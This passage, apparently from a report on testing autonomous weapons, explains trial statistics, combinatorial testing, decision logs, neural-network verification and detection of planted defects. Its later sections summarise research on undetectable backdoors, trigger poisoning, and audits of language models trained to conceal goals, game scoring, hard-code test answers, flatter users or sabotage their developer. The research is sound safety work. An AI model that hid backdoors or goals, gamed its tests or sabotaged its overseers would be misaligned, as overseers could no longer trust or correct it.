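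Weapon testers have far fewer trials to draw on. The example drone destroys itself when it attacks, so each complete live trial uses up a drone. If a programme could afford 30 live attacks and all 30 succeeded, the testers could rule out only failure rates above 9.5 percent. They can test the recogniser alone many more times by flying the drone without a warhead and recording what it would have attacked, but those trials leave out the final dive.

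*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recognises that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. It proposes treating them like newly qualified doctors in a hospital. The army would first field only the least risky function, under supervision, and the system would record what it would have done with the riskier ones. The drone might spend its first year as a scout that marks armoured vehicles on a map. During that year it would make thousands of decisions under the real usage profile, including some about tractors in October, without killing anyone. Somebody would still have to review the recordings to decide which decisions were wrong, and the enemy might behave differently once the drones began to attack.

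### Choosing among billions of conditions

Soil is only one of the conditions that could matter. The Department of Defense guidebook also lists temperature, humidity, cloud, rain, sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions, among others. If testers choose 20 factors and allow each only three settings, there are 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. With six more factors, there are 2.5 trillion. Simulation can cover far more of these than a test range can, though less realistically, but no programme can test them all in flight. Testers call the range of conditions in which they understand the system's behaviour "coverage", and they have to extend it by testing a very small sample of the combinations.

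Changing one factor at a time is wasteful. In a designed experiment, testers change several at once according to a plan, as in these four flights:

| Flight | Vehicle | Soil | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lorry | Green crops | High |
| 2 | Lorry | Ploughed | Low |
| 3 | Tractor | Green crops | Low |
| 4 | Tractor | Ploughed | High |

The testers find the effect of the vehicle by comparing the drone's average score in the two tractor flights with its average in the two lorry flights. Each pair of flights includes both soils and both sun angles, so those influences cancel out. The testers use the same four flights to find the effects of soil and sun angle.

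They are also a small example of combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, in which every combination of settings for any *t* factors appears in at least one test. Here *t* is 2, so every pair of settings, such as a tractor with a low sun, appears somewhere in the table. The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors with three settings each produce 1,710 pairs, but each flight covers 190 of them, and fewer than 20 well-chosen flights can cover them all.

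The method assumes that a few settings are enough to trigger most faults. For hand-written code, this can be a good assumption. One unusual setting was enough to make the drone get lost at the Greenwich meridian. The Patriot failure at Dhahran required two, a long run without a restart and a very fast target. Tests that covered every pair of settings would have exposed the clock error, but only if somebody had listed running time as a factor and chosen 100 hours as one of its settings.

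The four flights in the table don't include a tractor on ploughed soil under a low sun. If the drone fails only when all three occur together, it will pass every flight. Three-way testing would include this case, but with 20 factors it would have to cover 30,780 combinations of three settings, and the failure might also depend on a fourth.

Learned components make the bet worse because the recogniser responds to patterns of pixels that may not correspond to any factor a tester would think of writing down. Results between the tested points are also uncertain. An engineer who loads a bridge with ten tonnes and then with thirty can be fairly confident about twenty, but Littlewood and Strigini object to reasoning this way about software because its failures come from particular combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. The guidebook makes a similar point about learned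 components, which may have no physical model that predicts their outputs consistently.

Testers can't apply the 3/*n* formula to flights they chose to be as varied as possible, because those flights are not a random sample of use. Twenty flights chosen this way can catch defects that 1,000 random ones would miss, but testers can't estimate a failure rate from them, even if all twenty succeed.

Programmers also measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that have run at least once during testing. In hand-written software, it can reveal a gap in the tests. If the drone's program has one set of instructions for western longitudes and another for eastern ones, and the testers fly only in the west, code coverage will show that the eastern instructions have never run. But in a neural network, a picture of a tank and a picture of a tractor usually pass through the same multiplications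 and additions, with the same weights, so a single photograph can bring the recogniser's code coverage close to 100 percent. Whether the recogniser's answer is right depends on the numbers in those calculations, which code coverage does not measure.

### What earlier knowledge is worth

The 3/*n* limit is based only on a weapon's test results. A Bayesian analysis also includes what engineers know about the weapon from other sources. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results.

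In Littlewood and Strigini's version, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the prior. After a time *t₀* without failure, the probability that the system will run for a further time *t* without failing is

((*b* + *t₀*) / (*b* + *t₀* + *t*))^*a*

Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 represents an observer who knows nothing in advance. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, this observer would give it a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 without failure.

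If *a* stays at 1, *b* acts as a number of failure-free hours added to those observed in testing. The same holds when testers count missions instead of hours, so prior knowledge can be expressed as a number of clean missions. To claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent after only 300 clean missions, testers need prior knowledge equivalent to about 2,700 more. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. To conclude after only a thousand hours of failure-free testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, an observer must have believed nearly that before testing began.

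A contractor's good record gives only limited assurance about its next system. If its nine earlier recognisers all met their requirements, and the analyst had no opinion before the first, the expected probability that the tenth will meet its own is 10/11, or about 91 percent. This figure holds only if the tenth project resembles the other nine, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity between two software projects.

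Knowledge of a mechanism can be worth far more than more successful tests. Once the GAO auditors had found the Patriot's faulty time conversion, further trials would have added almost nothing. A formal proof can similarly reduce the need for trials of the short program that keeps the drone inside its boundary. If the proof covers every position, it does not matter how often each one occurs in tests or in combat. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the drone, so testers still have to check that the real navigation receiver reports the right position.

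For the recogniser, engineers have no such mechanism to reason from. Porter and colleagues argue that testers of black box systems cannot draw conclusions about scenarios they have not tested. The contractor might offer the excellent laboratory score as prior knowledge, but that score came from photographs taken in summer, so it is almost no evidence of how the recogniser will handle a tractor in October. To make up for the missing 2,700 missions, the engineers would have to find out what the network is responding to.

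## Looking inside the system: code review, proof and recorded decisions

In the Department of Defense guidebook's example, a driverless car brakes for a shade of red. It can get the same perfect score on a test route as a car whose vision component responds to red octagons, and engineers could not distinguish the two by running a thousand more laps. If they found out what each component responds to, they would know which car would brake for a red lorry.

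### The argument for understandable systems

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Pentagon, conclude that mission results and tests from the outside cannot show that a system's decisions are dependable. Testers also need to see how the parts that make the decisions work. The argument has four steps:

1. Tests from the outside cover a very small sample of the conditions a system could meet.
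2. Success in those conditions is evidence about other conditions only if something links the two.
3. A known mechanism provides a link, because it tells testers which untested conditions will cause a failure.
4. Testers who understand the mechanism can therefore draw conclusions about conditions they have never tried.

Testers usually rely on statistics or physics to predict field performance from test results. The statistical approach needs trials that match actual use, but Sparrow and colleagues expect that for autonomous systems nobody will know the right distribution to sample from, even without an enemy who changes it. Learned components usually have no physical theory to rely on either, so testers are left with examining how the system works internally.

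If testers know that the vision component responds to red and ignores shape, they can predict that the car will stop for a red lorry and drive past a stop sign that has faded to pink. Four pictures are enough for a first check: a red octagon, a green octagon, a red square and a green square. Repeating the original route would not show whether the car responds to colour or shape, because the route contained only red octagons.

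The argument gives weaker support to the claim that evaluators *need* this knowledge. Sparrow and colleagues themselves exempt systems such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple, easily understood measurement with a threshold. Testers can cover the whole range of that measurement without having to explain the system's behaviour. An account of a mechanism can also be correct but incomplete. If the vision component responded to white lettering as well as to the colour red, predictions based on red alone might be right about lorries but wrong about some advertising boards.

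### Code, records and learned patterns

"Understanding" a system can mean being able to read its program, having a record of what it did at each stage, or knowing what its neural network has learned. A contractor could make any one of these possible without the others.

Readable code supports the strongest conclusions because an engineer can work out what a few lines will do with inputs nobody has tried, as the auditors did with the Patriot's clock. But the Department of Defense guidebook warns that large, complex programs can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly, even when they contain no machine learning. Testers also have to know which parts of a weapon they can read. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns about "hidden AI", learned components that users and testers may not know about. It recommends contracts that require developers to disclose how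 they built each part.

A record of intermediate states logs what the system perceived, inferred and chose to do. It helps engineers find where a particular run went wrong. Unlike code, it covers only runs that have taken place.

According to Sparrow and colleagues, techniques from "explainable artificial intelligence" can sometimes reveal which features of a picture raise or lower a trained network's score, but they require detailed access to the network's structure and weights. A tester who can only feed in pictures and read off labels cannot use them.

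The guidebook also describes a vehicle that keeps learning after the army has fielded it. After getting stuck on fallen branches, the vehicle starts avoiding brown surfaces. Nobody has edited its code, and a log of its routes might look ordinary because, according to the guidebook, the change would probably be barely perceptible. Testers would have to discover that the vehicle was reacting to brown before they could ask how it would cope with a mission across brown terrain.

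The army in the drone example could likewise have all the drone's code and complete logs of every flight, and still not know that the recogniser's score depends on the soil.

### What a decision log can show

The guidebook uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for recording a system's internal states. Engineers build in tools that record the sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and how it reached each decision. Testers then vary the conditions and see how the records change.

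Sparrow and colleagues divide a decision into perception, reasoning and selection. A log of the drone's October mission might contain the records below, each listed with the faults an engineer would suspect if it were the first wrong one.

| Stage | Record | Faults to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Sharp picture of a tractor on ploughed soil | Dirty lens, broken sensor |
| Perception | "Armoured vehicle", score 0.93 | Coding error, unsuitable algorithm, poor training data |
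| Reasoning | Armoured vehicle 400 metres ahead, inside the boundary | Error in tracking or navigation |
| Selection | Attack | Wrong rules or priorities |

The engineer reads down the table and stops at perception, because the picture is good and the label is wrong. The good picture rules out the camera, but not a coding error. To check for one, the engineer can run the saved picture through a reference copy of the network on another computer. If the copy gives "tractor", something in the drone's software is corrupting the picture before it reaches the network, perhaps by swapping the red and blue channels. If the copy also gives "armoured vehicle", the cause is in the trained network.

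It takes longer to tell whether an error comes from poor training data or an unsuitable algorithm. The engineer can add pictures of tractors on ploughed land and train again. If the error disappears on new pictures, the data were probably the cause. If it persists, the algorithm may be unable to learn the difference, or the camera may not capture enough detail to show it. Sparrow and colleagues expect that engineers will have to try several algorithms and several samples of data. Rare cases are especially difficult because engineers tend to reuse the few examples they have, so their test sets all look alike.

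Logs are most clearly useful when an accident has several possible explanations. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Before the investigators had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed what might have happened. The software might have made a perception error, by mistaking the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or by misjudging where the pedestrian was relative to the road. It might have made a reasoning error, by predicting that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly but left the braking to the safety driver, because its designers knew that it raised too many false alarms. All four would look the same to a bystander, but each calls for a different repair.

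In some cases the log will contain no mistake. Two Tesla cars on autopilot ran into stationary fire engines at about 60 miles an hour. Sparrow and colleagues explain that the radar raised many false alarms about stationary objects when the car was moving, so the designers had the software ignore them and relied on the driver. If so, every stage probably worked as intended. Engineers could not fix this by finding a bug, because the designers had accepted a greater risk of missing obstacles in order to reduce needless braking.

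Logs also make successful tests more informative. When the drone leaves a lorry alone on the range, testers count a success. If the log records a score of 0.79 for the lorry and the threshold for attack is 0.80, they also learn that the drone came close to attacking it.

The records may be hard for a person to interpret. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a machine's world model, the store of information it uses to make decisions, will usually look nothing like a human's. Testers have to translate it before they can compare it with what was there. They also have to distinguish a world model that is wrong from one that is incomplete. A driverless car that measures only the grip of its wheels may brake badly on ice even though everything in its world model is true, because the model does not include temperature. Similarly, if the drone's world model does not include people, its log will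 never show an error about a farmer.

A log cannot reveal the red-shade defect on the test route either. At every stop sign, the faulty car would log "stop sign", just as the car without the defect would. The two cars differ inside the perception stage, and the log records only that stage's output.

The guidebook says cognitive instrumentation is likely to add complexity and cost, produce more data than testers can easily handle, and sometimes leave an AI component unexplained. Its other chapters often list software or standards under tools and resources, but this one says that "resources are lacking" and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI. Sparrow and colleagues had called this kind of instrumentation an open challenge in 2018, so the Pentagon had known of the gap for seven years when it published the guidebook.

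### Proving a property of a neural network

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a statement holds for every input in a range, whereas a test checks only one input. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five numbers: the distance to another aircraft, its direction, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. They then score five pieces of advice, which range from carrying on to turning sharply left or right. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about these networks.

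A proof begins with an input region, which is a range for each of the five numbers. An engineer might choose ranges that describe another aircraft close by, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. The engineer then specifies a property that the outputs must have throughout the region, for example that the network never recommends carrying on.

The solver searches the region for a counterexample, a set of five numbers for which the network's advice is "carry on". If it finds one, the engineer can feed those numbers to the network and watch it fail. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every point in the region. It may also run out of time before doing either.

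The region contains infinitely many points, so the solver cannot try them one by one. Instead, it relies on the simplicity of the network's parts. Each hidden unit, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), calculates a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not.

A toy network with two such units is enough to show the method. Suppose it takes a distance *x*, between 0 and 4 kilometres, and calculates an alarm score *y*:

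- *h₁* = max(0, *x* − 2)
- *h₂* = max(0, 2 − *x*)
- *y* = 3 − *h₁* − *h₂*

The alarm sounds whenever *y* is above zero, and the engineer wants to prove that it sounds at every distance in the range. A quick estimate does not settle the matter. Neither *h₁* nor *h₂* can exceed 2, so *y* is at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which leaves room for a silent alarm. But this estimate allows both units to be at their maximum together, and that never happens. The solver therefore splits the problem:

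- If *x* is 2 or more, *h₂* is zero and *y* = 5 − *x*, which is at least 1.
- If *x* is 2 or less, *h₁* is zero and *y* = 1 + *x*, which is also at least 1.

The two cases cover the whole range, so the alarm always sounds. If the designer had used 1.5 instead of 3, the solver would have found a counterexample at *x* = 4, where *y* is −0.5.

Splitting also makes large networks hard to verify. With 300 units there can be up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex puts off splitting a unit for as long as it can, and many units never need to be split. Newer programs calculate rough limits for the whole network, like the −1 above, and split only where those limits are too loose to decide the question.

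### How far the provers reach

Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven of them. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. A program earns ten points for each proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The penalty matters because the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it.

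The problems varied greatly in size. The table lists some of the networks the organisers set. A program could run out of time on any of them.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

VGGNet-16 is a full-sized image classifier, so size alone no longer prevents verification, but the type of network still matters a great deal. Transformers, a more complicated design, were so hard to verify that researchers cut them down to two or three layers. These smaller networks labelled only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly, which is too few for any army to buy them.

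Proving that each piece of advice is right also does not prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because the advice changes the drone's course, which changes the next five inputs, and so on. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for this closed-loop problem, in which programs must analyze the network and the vehicle's motion together.

### Proofs for ordinary software

Most of a weapon's software is ordinary code rather than a neural network, and proving properties of ordinary code has recently become much easier. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the firm Theorem. Such work used to take experts years; the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

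Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Claude started with existing fuzz tests, turned them into formal statements about all inputs, and then proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

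Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker is a small program that engineers have themselves verified and that rejects any invalid step. Nobody therefore has to read the whole proof, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it, or how many bad attempts came first.

While constructing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. Some had gone unnoticed for years. One was a buffer overflow, triggered only by certain inputs, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The defects remained even though computers had already tested the software far more heavily than anyone could test a weapon on a range.

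The same approach could prove that the drone's boundary code doesn't crash, but code can fail without crashing. The Patriot's clock drifted without causing a crash, and a drone could lose its boundary at the Greenwich meridian without a memory error. To cover such failures, the engineers would have to write down what the code is supposed to achieve and prove that it does so. Anthropic's proofs also cover only a modelled processor and operating system.

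Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They work for a verification company and so have an interest in this claim, but their reasoning is sound, because a checker compares a program with its specification and cannot show whether the specification is what anybody wanted. Wang, Farrell and colleagues address the same bottleneck in *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*. Deriving formal properties from requirements in ordinary language is difficult, so they built a system that uses a language model to help, and evaluated it on nine control systems from Lockheed Martin.

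### Why nobody can prove that a picture shows a tank

An army's requirements may include "recognise armoured vehicles". To prove that a recogniser meets this requirement, engineers would have to define which combinations of pixel values show an armoured vehicle.

This was possible for ACAS Xu because each of its inputs means something by itself. For example, "less than 500 metres away" is a limit on one number. In an image, the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and the same tank produces different pixel values when it turns, moves into shade or drives behind a hedge. A written rule that picked out all the pictures of tanks and no others would already be a perfect recogniser, so the army would not need to train a network.

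Researchers therefore prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one picture whose label they know and show that the network gives the same label to every picture that differs from it only slightly. In the vision transformer problems that Kaulen and colleagues describe, each of a picture's 3,072 values may change by at most 1/255 of the full scale, which is one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This allows about 3^3,072 different pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A proof therefore covers far more cases than any test could, but they all look like the same picture to a person.

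Changing green crops into ploughed soil alters thousands of values in the picture by far more than one step, so a robustness proof for a tractor in June does not cover a tractor in October. Testers could also prove robustness around the October picture, in which the drone mistakes the tractor for a tank, but that would only guarantee that the drone makes the same mistake when the light changes very slightly.

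One problem in the competition comes closer to a specification for images. Its proposers trained a network to generate pictures of the view from a car, given the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Engineers can join the two networks and check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance as all five numbers vary over a small range. The requirement is then stated in terms of distance instead of pixels, and the combined network has only five inputs, the same number as ACAS Xu.

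However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which in the competition were at most 64 pixels on each side. If engineers trained a generator for the drone on the contractor's summer photographs, it would probably never produce a tractor on ploughed soil, and the proof would leave out the same cases as the original tests. Instead of writing a specification, the engineers would have to show that a simulator is realistic.

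### Whether performance is enough

People trust many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it acts, and armies issue rifles without examining how each soldier's brain makes decisions. If a drone makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would replace, it may seem odd to reject it because nobody can explain what its weights do.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an essay on the ethics of developing such weapons, recommends that testers compare a system with the available alternatives, including a human. A good test record can justify trust in a system without any theory of how it works, if the trials resemble actual use and failures occur often enough to measure their rate.

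The comparison with established devices helps the objectors less when failures have to be very rare. Sparrow and colleagues use the example of explosives, which the military fields only after establishing that the chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million, or one in ten million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through trials alone would take about three million or thirty million trials without an accident, which is more than anyone runs. An accident-free record is not enough for approval, so engineers combine as many trials as are practical with an analysis of how the device works.

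The ethics essay uses Roff and Danks's distinction between trust based on predictable performance and trust based on knowing a person's values and beliefs, which gives some confidence about how that person will act in an unforeseen situation. A commander can question a soldier and draw on a lifetime's experience of other people. According to the essay, this second kind of trust is much harder to develop in a machine.

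Soldiers also make different mistakes from one another. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. A soldier who can't tell a tractor from a tank endangers one farm, but if the army has 10,000 copies of a drone with that defect, they could all encounter tractors on ploughed soil in the same week of October. A modest average failure rate can completely hide the risk of simultaneous failures.

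Explanations can also mislead. Suppose a tool highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the vision component's output, and it highlights the stop sign. An engineer might be reassured, but the highlighting would look much the same whether the component was responding to the sign's octagonal shape or its red paint. A wrong explanation could be worse than none if it persuaded testers to stop looking for defects.

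This is a good reason to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the sign's colour and shape separately. The guidebook's account of cognitive instrumentation already pairs the records with experiments of this kind. Testers still need explanations, because without any idea of the mechanism they would hardly know which experiment to try. Controlled trials are needed to find out how often such tools lead people to real defects.

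The third objection is that insisting on models simple enough for engineers to read could reduce accuracy. Nobody has managed to write readable rules for recognising a tank, and a weapon that misses more tanks or hits more tractors is not safer because its rules are easy to read. CNAS acknowledges that machine learning can produce new tactics with better performance. It advises developers to weigh those gains against the concerns of testers and operators, who may otherwise refuse to adopt the system. This advice doesn't settle how much accuracy is worth giving up.

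An army can avoid part of the choice between accuracy and inspectable code by using a neural network for recognition and requiring readable, provable code for navigation, boundaries and the firing sequence. For the recogniser itself, the accuracy lost by using a simpler model depends on where engineers measure it. Suppose the drone's network scores 97 percent in the laboratory, and a simpler model that uses only the outline of the vehicle scores 92. Some of the five-point difference may come from the network's use of the soil, which helps it in the contractor's photographs but misleads it in October. The laboratory scores don't show how much, so the army would have to test both models on tractors in ploughed fields.

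## Experiments on finding defects: planted faults and automated search

If understanding a weapon's software helps testers, those with inspection tools should find defects that others miss. Researchers can check this by planting a defect. They train a network to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appears, give the network to people who don't know the trigger, and count how often they find it with and without a given tool.

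Planting a defect is the fairest test of the claim because the researchers know the right answer. With a natural defect, nobody can be sure whether a convincing explanation is correct. A network with a planted defect also behaves almost normally on ordinary test pictures, so repeating the standard tests will not expose the trigger. Researchers can include clean networks to measure false alarms, because a tool that flagged every network would find every defect but be useless to an army.

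### Explanations and unsuspected cues

The engineers who built the drone did not know that soil affected its decisions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one version, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could estimate bone age from the tag instead of the bones. In others, the false cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

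To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as defective if it reassigned more than 85 percent of these images to the class linked with the cue. They then tried three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the pixels that most affect an answer. Concept scores measure how much the answer depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence rankings list the training images that contributed most to the answer.

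The heat maps picked out the tag when the X-ray contained it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, their similarity to the ideal map averaged between 0.65 and 0.81 in the bone-age task. But the maps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a tester could easily have rejected a sound network. The heat maps and concept scores did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

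Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for defective networks:

| Explanation shown | Not warned about false cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 |
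| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the network. The other explanations made people more cautious, but the influence ranking also lowered the unwarned group's score for a normal network from 4 to 3, so some of this caution may have been general wariness. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation tool and argues that some may detect an unknown cue. A person would still have to notice the cue in the explanation and realise that it was false. In the experiment with volunteers, the tools were more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one.

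### Reconstructing a trigger

A heat map can only mark something that is already in the picture. If testers have no photograph of a tractor on ploughed soil, heat maps will not reveal the soil problem to them. Feature synthesis tools instead build an image from scratch, adjusting it until the network gives a chosen answer. Testers hope the resulting image will look like the trigger.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A smiley-face sticker made the network label a picture "bullfrog", and a fork anywhere in the picture could make it choose "cicada". Other triggers changed the texture of the whole image, for example to jaguar fur. For each sticker or texture, the researchers needed to alter only one training image in 3,000.

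The researchers first gave 16 heat-map tools pictures in which the trigger was visible. Most struggled to beat a simple program that outlines the edges of objects. The researchers then showed the output of nine synthesis tools to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from a list of eight. Guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time. No single tool raised the average score above 50 percent, and none worked for the texture triggers. People who saw the output of all nine tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

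Multiple choice also makes the task easier than real testing, because the drone's testers would not have a list of eight possibilities that included brown soil.

In a 2024 competition on the same triggers and four new ones, one entry used an image generator to make the reconstructed triggers easier to recognise, and it had the second-highest average among the competitors. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 92 percent of people identified a clownfish from the entry's pictures and 85 percent identified a fork, but only 3 percent identified an apple. That is much worse than guessing, so the apple pictures must have led people to a wrong answer. The tool's caption for the apple was "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands".

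### The TrojAI programme

The competition entry came out of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. It focused on finished networks whose buyers may know little about the training data, as when an army buys a recogniser from a contractor. In each round, teams submitted software to detect whether a network contained a planted trigger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran these detectors on networks the teams had not seen, some with triggers and some without. The rounds began with image classifiers and later included object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models.

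Two approaches stood out, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks a network's weights for statistical oddities without running the network. It is fast and works best on small networks when testers have similar networks for comparison, but in large networks the traces of a trigger become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer to an input that produces it. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful method in the competitive rounds, especially as networks grew.

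Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of network. A detector that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it. Removing a trigger without damaging the network is still an unsolved problem. So if the army learned that its recogniser had a planted trigger, it could not be certain that the contractor's repair had removed the trigger.

In one TrojAI experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from a language model's internal activity whether the trigger for a planted defect was active. They measured success as the chance that a triggered text would score higher than an untriggered one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across triggers in 40 models, the average was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the model had been trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The classifiers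 had to learn from texts containing the trigger, so they would not have helped anyone who had not yet discovered it.

The programme found that networks also develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these much like planted triggers. This is the programme's most relevant finding for the drone, whose response to brown soil is a defect of this kind. Reese and colleagues found that some methods built to catch sabotage can also help find and fix accidental flaws.

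### Defects that no feasible test would reveal

Suppose a dishonest engineer at the contractor wants the drone to ignore certain vehicles. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the engineer could do this in a way testers could not feasibly detect. Their method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered recogniser checks whether tiny details of a picture form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Testers who can only feed in pictures would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one picture on which the altered and original versions differ.

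Testers who can read the weights might notice the extra machinery. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple types of network, the engineer can prevent this by following the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers used in it. No efficient program can distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering, even with all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume, as much of cryptography does, that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

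The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage. A trigger hidden this well would almost never occur by chance, whereas an accidental defect can be triggered by something as common as a tractor on ploughed soil. To guard against sabotage, the army would do better to control how the contractor trains the network, for instance by supplying the random numbers used in training, than to rely on inspecting the finished product.

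*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of training examples cannot hide a defect this well. If training can teach one network the rule that defines the trigger, the same procedure can teach it to another. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule. In experiments on four language models, rules that were easy to plant were also easy to recover, and a rule that proved too hard to recover could not be planted either. The difficulty for a tester is getting the examples, since a tester who already had images of tractors in October could find the drone's defect just by running the recogniser on them.

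### Audits of language models

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and no team could repeat the exercise once it knew the objective.

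Automated investigators can repeat the exercise as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their automated investigator identified the hidden goal in only 13 percent of runs, partly because it stuck to early guesses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42 percent.

AuditBench extends the experiment to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering the user. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations or invented documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to reveal it. An automated investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

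With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to the target's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some models, raising average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, but they slightly reduced average success on models with the stronger training against disclosure. One tool, intended to make the target more honest, cut overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because the target began reporting faults it did not have.

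Investigators often failed to identify a defect even when they had evidence of it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A tool that examined the model's internals found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. Adebayo and colleagues' volunteers had the same trouble.

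Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't measure false alarms on clean models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included clean models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide, and two clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well.

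These percentages do not apply to a weapon. The most successful tools work by getting a language model to produce revealing text, whereas the drone's recogniser produces only a label and a score. Tools that read internal activity could in principle work on a vision or control network, but TrojAI's experience suggests that adapting them would take a lot of work and might fail. The difficulty of forming the right hypothesis probably does carry over, since it appeared with both images and text.

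### Searching for failures from outside

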